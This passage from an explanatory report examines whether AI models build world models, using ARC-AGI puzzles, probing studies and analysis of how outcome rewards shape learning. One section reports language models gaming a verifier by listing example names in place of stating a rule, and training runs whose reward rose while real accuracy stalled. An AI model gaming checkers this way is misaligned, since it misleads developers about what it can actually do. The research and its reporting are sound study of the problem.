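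These results are consistent with the earlier probe results. A network can contain a representation of the board that probes can read, and use it to choose moves, without relying on it when learning something else about the game from a few examples. Solving an unfamiliar puzzle depends on learning from a few examples.

### What language models keep track of

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for tracked states in general language models. They gave the models short texts about seven boxes. A text might put a peach in Box 1, add a watch, remove a jar from Box 2, and then ask what Box 1 contains. A model could keep a running record of every box, or it could wait for the question and then collect whatever the text says about Box 1.

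CodeLlama-13B showed the second pattern. Just before the answer, probes for the contents of the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Probes for the location of every object were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% by chance. The model seems to gather the relevant statements in parallel when the question comes, rather than work through the changes in order.

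The Othello work suggests that the low figure could result from using the wrong labels for the probes. But the team also traced how the model handles each kind of change. The model handles removal by marking an object as something not to mention. The mark isn't tied to a particular box, so the model might, for instance, fail to mention a peach that someone takes out of Box 1 and later puts in Box 4. The team predicted several kinds of failure from this mechanism, confirmed them, and partly repaired them by cancelling the mark.

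The models in this experiment answered without writing out any steps. A model that writes down the contents of each box as it goes can read its earlier notes instead of having to work everything out in one pass. Tang and colleagues cite research showing that chain-of-thought eases this limit.

The same-state test also reveals inconsistencies in language models. Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" gives the same arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fully determined the arrangement, but passed the same-state test only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 110B, passed 53% of the time. All eight are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current reasoning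 models.

A more recent experiment shows that in language models, too, information can be readable from the activations without being used. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested whether Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, working as an agent, kept track of a file's lock value. A probe could read the value almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 to 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then copied activations from one run into another with a different value.

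Copying only the part that the probe reads had a fairly small effect on the model's answer. Copying the part that differed on average between the two kinds of run had about as much effect as copying everything. The most readable trace of the lock value was therefore not the one that most affected the answer.

### Puzzles grouped by operation

Mondorf and colleagues looked inside models as they read the grid puzzles of ConceptARC-100. They recorded the activations of Qwen3.5-27B at the end of the third example, when it had seen everything it needed to infer the rule. For each puzzle, they averaged the activations over eight different sets of examples to reduce the effect of particular grids' details.

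They then compared each puzzle's activations with those of two others, one requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and one requiring a different operation. If the activations contained no information about the operation, the puzzle with the same operation would be closer half of the time. At layer 39, it was closer 73.4% of the time. When they matched puzzles by concept instead, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. In the early layers, the layout of the grids mattered most.

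Puzzles with the same operation may also look alike, so the team compared only puzzles with the same type of layout and similar visual features, such as grid size and number of changed cells. In this comparison, the figure for operations fell only to 71.6%, while the visual features alone gave about 60%. The model must therefore represent something about the operation beyond these features.

But a solver has to know which objects to change as well as which operation to apply, and at layer 39 grouping by how objects are selected was the weakest, at 57.7%. In the ConceptARC puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Claude, Gemini and o3 all stated rules that remove objects, but only Claude's was the intended rule. Activations that group puzzles by operation could therefore look much the same whether a model uses the intended rule or an unintended one.

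The team says that the link between these groups and the model's behaviour is only correlational, because nobody has changed the activations to see whether the answers change. It suggests shifting a puzzle's activations towards another group, for instance from recolouring to moving, and checking whether the model then applies the other operation. It would also help to know whether grouping is stronger for puzzles that the model solves on all ten test grids. The measurements come from before Qwen starts to reason, so they can't show what it works out later.

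### Old words with new meanings

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) followed Alibaba's large language model QwQ-32B as it reasoned about BlocksWorld puzzles. BlocksWorld is a standard planning task in which a solver rearranges stacks of blocks. In the "mystery" version, misleading words replace the usual terms. For example, "attack" might mean picking up a block, and a block "craves" the one beneath it. The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of the mystery ones.

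The team made 15 sets of substitute words and recorded how QwQ represented each action at different points in its reasoning. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the representations of the same action under different names became more alike, while those of different actions became less alike. For example, the representation of "attack" came to depend more on what the action does in the puzzle and less on the word's usual meaning.

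This could have been a side effect of longer reasoning. To test that, the team took representations from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in QwQ's reasoning on other puzzles. Accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%, and representations averaged across the different sets of words had the strongest effect. The improved representations therefore helped cause the better results, but QwQ still failed on more than half of the puzzles.

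Of the experiments on representations described here, this one comes closest to showing a large model building part of a world model during a run. But the puzzle states its rules, so QwQ had to work out what the substitute words meant but didn't have to discover the mechanics by trial. BlocksWorld was probably also in its training data. When the substitute words were random strings, QwQ identified the game by name, and the team excluded those cases from its analysis of representations.

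QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the words, and was lowest with words that were already related, such as "plant" and "harvest". Related words seem to be harder to reinterpret than unrelated ones. ARC Prize described a similar problem in GPT-5.5, which interpreted new games as versions of Breakout or Tetris.

The adaptation does not depend on special training in reasoning. QwQ's base model, which lacks that training, changed its representations in much the same way when it read QwQ's reasoning. According to the team, a reasoning model differs in that it produces the long text in which these changes can take place. If so, a harness that discards this reasoning may also force the model to rebuild the representations it formed while writing the text.

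### From one domain to an unfamiliar game

The networks trained on Othello, taxi routes and orbits had millions of examples from one domain, so training could give Othello-GPT separate rules for particular squares. A large model that meets a new ARC-AGI-3 game has only the record of its own moves, so it has to build a model of the game from things it can already represent. Neither Othello-GPT's board nor the taxi network's flawed map is evidence about whether it can do this.

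The state-tracking experiments also differ from ARC-AGI-3 in what the solver has to infer. Othello-GPT received the moves but never saw the board, and the box texts describe changes without listing the final contents, so the model has to work out the state. In ARC-AGI-3, most of the state is on the screen and the player has to discover the rules. Failing to track seven boxes would therefore matter mainly in games that hide part of the state, such as the player's position in a scrolling world.

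Part of a world model may also lie outside the network. For the game tu93, GPT-6 Astra wrote its theory of how the patrols move into a program, patrol_solver.py. A probe of the activations could miss that theory even though Astra could run the program and use its predictions.

Nobody outside OpenAI can probe Astra, because the company has not released its weights. But the same-state test requires only the model's answers, and ARC-AGI-3 would suit it because its games are deterministic. A researcher could find two sequences of moves in a public game that lead to the same state, including anything hidden. The model would be given each history in a separate conversation and asked to predict the result of the same ten further moves.

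If its predictions differed, they would depend on the route as well as the state, as they did for the program that always turned back. Matching predictions would be weaker evidence, because a model with a consistent but false theory, such as Opus 4.7's belief about clicking in ka59, could also produce them. The researcher would also have to make the ten moves in the real game and compare the results with the predictions.

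## What training rewards and how that shapes what models learn

Othello-GPT learned separate rules for particular squares, and the taxi network learned which turns usually follow which. Training rewarded both models only for predicting the next move or turn, which local rules did well.

Language models are also scored on their results during two stages of training. In pretraining, a model predicts the next word in a vast amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and the algorithm makes rewarded attempts more likely. For reasoning models, the reward often comes from a program that gives 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on how the model reached it.

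When reward depends only on the answer, two strategies that always lead to the same answers earn the same reward. Training then doesn't push the model to switch from one to the other, so the model will mostly keep using the one it used more often at the start.

### When a shortcut earns more than the rule

Suppose a model trains on 100 falling-block puzzles, and the block starts three rows above the floor in 97 of them. The shortcut "move the block down three rows" solves those 97 and fails on the other three. The intended rule, that the block falls to the floor, is correct for all 100. But to apply it, the model has to find the floor and count the rows, and it makes mistakes on five of the 97, so it gets 95 right, two fewer than with the shortcut.

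The table also includes 20 puzzles in which the gap is never three. The model gets one of them wrong when it uses the intended rule.

| Puzzles | Right with the shortcut | Right with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 training puzzles | 97 | 95 |
| 20 puzzles with other gaps | 0 | 19 |
| All 120 | 97 | 114 |

On the original 100 puzzles, training makes the shortcut more likely. A developer who watched only the training score would see it rise from 95% to 97% as the model switched from the intended rule to the shortcut. Training on all 120 puzzles would strongly favor the intended rule.

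Both strategies are right on 92 of the original 100 puzzles, so the other eight decide which one scores higher. Only the shortcut is right on five of these, and only the intended rule is right on three. The intended rule would score higher if six puzzles had other gaps instead of three and the model still got 95 right with it. It would also score higher if the model counted more reliably, since with only two slips it would get 98 right, compared with 97 for the shortcut. What a model learns from an outcome reward therefore depends on the mix of training tasks and on how reliably the model can carry out each strategy.

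### A checker that accepted lists

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a much cruder shortcut. They gave language models descriptions of trains, labeled each train as eastbound or westbound, and asked for a short logical rule that separates the two groups. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which labels every train in the set correctly but doesn't apply to any other train.

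The team checked every answer twice, the second time after renaming all the trains and cars. An answer that states a rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but one that lists names fails. By this test, OpenAI's GPT-5 used a shortcut on 4 of 1,000 tasks and the smaller GPT-5 nano on 368. More reasoning increased the number of shortcuts GPT-5 mini used, from none at low effort to more than 80 at high effort.

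The shortcuts were mostly a fallback for hard tasks. Among the hardest quarter of tasks, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for only 3% and used a shortcut for 74%. The team found no shortcuts in models that, as far as the team knows, had no training with verifiable rewards. But two of the three Olmo models with such training didn't use any either, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the training causes shortcuts.

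A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in the checker, which tested answers on the original trains for one copy and on the renamed trains for the other. With the first checker, the model's reward kept rising after about 250 steps, but its score on the renamed trains levelled off. By step 500, the two scores were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the second checker, they stayed close throughout. The team ran the experiment only once per checker and on one type of task, but the difference is large.

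A model can't solve an ARC-style puzzle just by listing the examples, because the list gives no answer for a new grid. It can still succeed with a rule that only happens to work on the new grid. Renumbering the colours at random during training could also help here, because a strategy that depends on the order of the numbers would often fail and receive less reward.

Every automatic checker misses some errors, so training can raise the checker's score while making answers less correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out when this happens and proposes a correction that uses a sample of answers that someone has audited for correctness, so the checker need not be perfect.

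### A win in training and a win during a test

ARC Prize wrote in May 2026 that after beating a level, a model was "unable to use that reward signal to enforce the correct actions". In training, a reward changes the weights, making the rewarded actions more likely whether or not the model understands why they worked. In an ordinary ARC-AGI-3 test, the weights stay fixed. After a win, the next level appears, and the model has to work out what it can learn about the game from winning and remember it. ARC Prize is therefore criticizing how the models reasoned within a run, and the harness can make such reasoning harder by discarding what the models reasoned earlier.

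Opus 4.7 won the first level of the game ka59 with a false theory of clicking. Rewarding that win in training would have made the model more likely to use the false theory. A reward for finishing the whole game would have worked better, because the theory failed on level 2. Later levels serve the same purpose as the 20 extra falling-block puzzles, provided that the reward counts them.

Some systems change their weights during a test. In test-time training, a network trains further on the examples in the puzzle it has to solve. *ARC Prize 2025* credits this method with the top scores in the foundation's 2024 and 2025 competitions.

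### The argument that dense practice solved the static puzzles

*ARC-AGI-3* suggests that training on millions of generated puzzles, whether intentional or not, helped models solve ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The private test puzzles resemble the public ones, so a model trained this way would have practised puzzles close to almost all of them and would have little or nothing left to work out during the test.

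Gemini 3 Deep Think's unprompted use of the benchmark's colour code is the main evidence that it practised on synthetic puzzles, but doesn't prove that it did. The model could have learned the code from the 400 training puzzles that ARC Prize published for solvers to learn from, or from discussions of them. ARC Prize (2025) acknowledged that it could not tell whether the overfitting was intentional and did not know how much it had helped.

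The evidence of practice is clearer in an earlier case. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained a version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). That version scored 75.7% on private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles within ARC Prize's cost limit. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so the score doesn't show how much the practice contributed.

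NVIDIA's NVARC team won the 2025 competition with a 4-billion-parameter model that combined training on synthetic puzzles with test-time training. The model solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the best result under the competition's tight computing limits. Still, the result shows that synthetic practice alone doesn't guarantee a high score.

If dense practice explains much of a model's success, the model should score lower on new puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues found that their eight pretrained models averaged 54.4% on ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31.2% on the new ConceptARC-100. But the scores may have dropped because the new puzzles are harder, and the models ranked in a similar order on both sets.

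A developer could test whether dense practice explains ARC scores by training two copies of a model, only one of them with synthetic grid puzzles, and comparing them on private ARC puzzles and on abstract puzzles in a different format. If it does, the copy trained on grid puzzles should do much better on ARC but little better on the other puzzles.

### What varied practice can teach

Training on millions of puzzles may also be how a model learns general rules. A model can memorise the answer to one puzzle, but memorising the answers to a million different puzzles takes up a lot of its capacity. Because these puzzles combine the same operations in new ways, learning operations such as finding objects, reflecting shapes and counting should work better than memorising answers. On this view, a model trained on synthetic puzzles can still have learned general rules, just as a person can from years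 of handling objects.

ARC Prize would reply that people can reason well in domains they know little about, while models still depend on training for specific tasks, even if they are now trained on reasoning instead of answers. The two sides disagree about how far an ability learned on one kind of puzzle extends to other kinds.

In a controlled experiment, Mondorf and colleagues trained VARC, a small network with 18 million parameters, from scratch on the 1,600 puzzles of ConceptARC-100. With the usual three examples per puzzle, it solved 17.6% of the test grids, and all ten grids on only 2% of the puzzles. When they retrained it with 24 examples per puzzle, it solved 77.4% of the same test grids, and all ten on 58.3% of the puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B, the best pretrained model, had solved all ten on 23.2%.

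VARC also became much more consistent. It solved all ten grids on 58% of the puzzles. If it had solved each grid independently with the same 77.4% chance of success, it would have solved all ten on only about 8% of the puzzles (0.774¹⁰ ≈ 0.08). If it had always solved either all of a puzzle's grids or none, the figure would have been 77%. The actual result is much closer to the second figure, which suggests that the retrained network usually either had a puzzle's rule or lacked it.

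With more examples, a shortcut is less likely to fit them all. If 70% of falling-block examples have a gap of three, the chance that three examples all have this gap is 34%, and "move down three rows" then fits everything the network has seen. With 24 examples, the chance is about 0.02%. The extra examples left VARC less room for shortcuts, as the 20 extra puzzles did in the invented training run. If the team made the same number of passes through the data, VARC also trained for eight times as many steps, which may explain part of the gain.

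The result provides little evidence about unfamiliar puzzles, because VARC learned a separate code for each of the 1,600 puzzles during training and was tested on new grids for those same puzzles. Unlike Qwen, it never had to infer a new rule from three examples, so its higher score doesn't show that it is better at abstract reasoning. The experiment does show that a small network can learn these rules when the training data is sufficient to determine them. Holding some puzzles out of training entirely would test whether learning many rules makes a new one easier to infer.

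### Abstractions that come from the training data

A person can solve the falling-block puzzle from three examples because they already know about falling, so they don't have to work out from the grids alone that the floor matters and the number three doesn't. In ARC Prize's 2024 article on o3, Chollet attributes similar prior knowledge to language models, which he thinks of as stores of "millions of useful mini-programs" learned from human writing. On this account, older models could fetch a program that fitted the prompt and run it, but o3 could also combine several into a new program for an unfamiliar task.

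Such an abstraction helps when the new task shares its structure, but misleads when it adds details the task lacks, as Breakout did for GPT-5.5. A more specific abstraction saves a player more work if it is right, but also leaves more to unlearn if it is wrong.

Training on text also rewards a model for learning to sort and compare numbers, since in most text it matters that 7 is larger than 4. In ARC grids, where digits stand for colours, this habit leads to unintended rules. Practice on ARC puzzles might correct it, because a model that reads 3 as green is less likely to treat it as larger than 2. If so, the familiarity with the colour code that ARC Prize takes as a sign of overfitting could also help a model find intended rules. Losing that help would be another reason for scores to fall when symbols replace the digits, as GPT-5.2's did.

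Too much training on one method can displace a better one. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on maths problems and tested them on problems that call for different strategies. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on polygon rotation by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%. But on matrix rank, the model did unusually well on the unfamiliar problems before training, and training reversed this. The paper attributes the reversal to brittle heuristics that training had entrenched.

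### Whether outcome rewards add strategies or sharpen them

If outcome rewards only make existing strategies more frequent, they can't teach a model to build world models unless it sometimes does so already. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for new strategies by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

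The following table uses two invented problems to show why the number of attempts matters.

| Model | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

This model is far more useful after training, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. In one training run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. On one set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.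 The team concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already do.

Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger model, had a different effect. The distilled model did better than its base model however many attempts they had. Training on another model's reasoning can therefore supply strategies that a model would rarely or never find by itself.

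A base model with hundreds of attempts might reach some correct answers by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and finds that reinforcement learning then helps at every number of attempts. But guessing is unlikely to explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. They also saw the crossover in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

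Other experiments challenge the conclusion more directly by teaching a model separate skills and testing whether reinforcement learning can combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a study in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as *f* and *g*, but withheld the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine functions, and this ability carried over to new settings. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve problems with more numbers than those in training and to build expressions with shapes they had not practised, although some shapes remained difficult.

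*Select and Improve* (2026) tested models that had learned the individual steps of some algebra problems. Reinforcement learning taught them to solve problems with three to five parts if they had also seen worked examples with two parts, but brought no improvement otherwise. *Composition-RL* (2026) also found that practice on two-part problems helps with longer ones. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on two-part problems solved 73.7% of three-part problems, compared with 46.4% after training on single problems.

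Qu offers an explanation that fits most of these results, which is that the outcome of training depends on whether a model can carry out each step of a solution and whether it ever produces a complete solution in the attempts that training allows. In Qu's experiments with three small models, reinforcement learning could fail even when a model had mastered every step, because it never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps fixed this.

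Yue and colleagues usually gave their models eight attempts at each problem during training. A model that solves a problem once in five attempts on average has an 83% chance of at least one success in eight. If it solves the problem only once in 100,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.008%, so training almost never has a success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point and uses a curriculum to bring harder problems within reach. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds real gains only when the training tasks are difficult for the model but not out of reach.

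In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 failed to combine turning and dipping, though it seemed able to do each separately. If a model combined them in even one run out of ten, training on such games could teach it to do so routinely. Such training might partly explain why scores rose so quickly between May and September 2026, but the companies have not described their training in enough detail to check.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, a model may still have a world model. If it builds a correct theory of a game in 2% of its runs before training and 90% after, the trained model usually builds correct theories, regardless of where the strategy came from. But their finding makes it less likely that outcome rewards alone could teach a model to build correct theories if it never did so before training.

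Most of these experiments use small models and problems in maths or logic, where the model writes one answer and gets one reward. Yue and colleagues suggest that their models may have found nothing new partly because they did not interact with an environment. Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 provide that interaction, so a model can try something unusual and see what happens. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the length of training also matters, because training first concentrates on strategies that are already likely and only later shifts towards unlikely ones that work.

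### Rewarding steps, predictions and short rules

A developer could reward the steps of a solution as well as the result. This would distinguish between two strategies that reach the same answer, but someone has to judge the steps, and rewarding them may not always be necessary. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof that in some settings, learning from outcomes is harder than learning with feedback on the steps by at most a factor that is polynomial in the solution's length. That factor can still be large in practice. If it were the square of the length, it would be a million for a solution of 1,000 tokens.

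In games, a developer could reward a model for correctly predicting the next screen. A run of 200 moves produces only one final result but allows 200 predictions, and a program can check each one. A model with a false theory of what clicking does would lose reward as soon as a click did something unexpected, even on a level it went on to win.

Rewarding correct predictions can also encourage shortcuts. An ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells. If a typical move changes ten of them, a model that always predicts no change gets 99.8% of the cells right without having learned anything about the game. The reward would have to focus on the cells that change and on moves for which rival theories of the game predict different screens. Even then, good predictions wouldn't guarantee a broader understanding, since the network that predicted orbits did so without learning the law of gravitation.

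Training can also favour short descriptions. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, starts each puzzle with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone. It looks for the shortest description of the grids, so it favours a rule that covers all the examples over a list of them. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones. These results can't come from dense practice, because the network sees no other puzzles. But if every example has a three-row gap beneath the object, "move down three rows" and "fall to the floor" both fit and are about equally short, so a preference for short rules doesn't determine which one the network learns.
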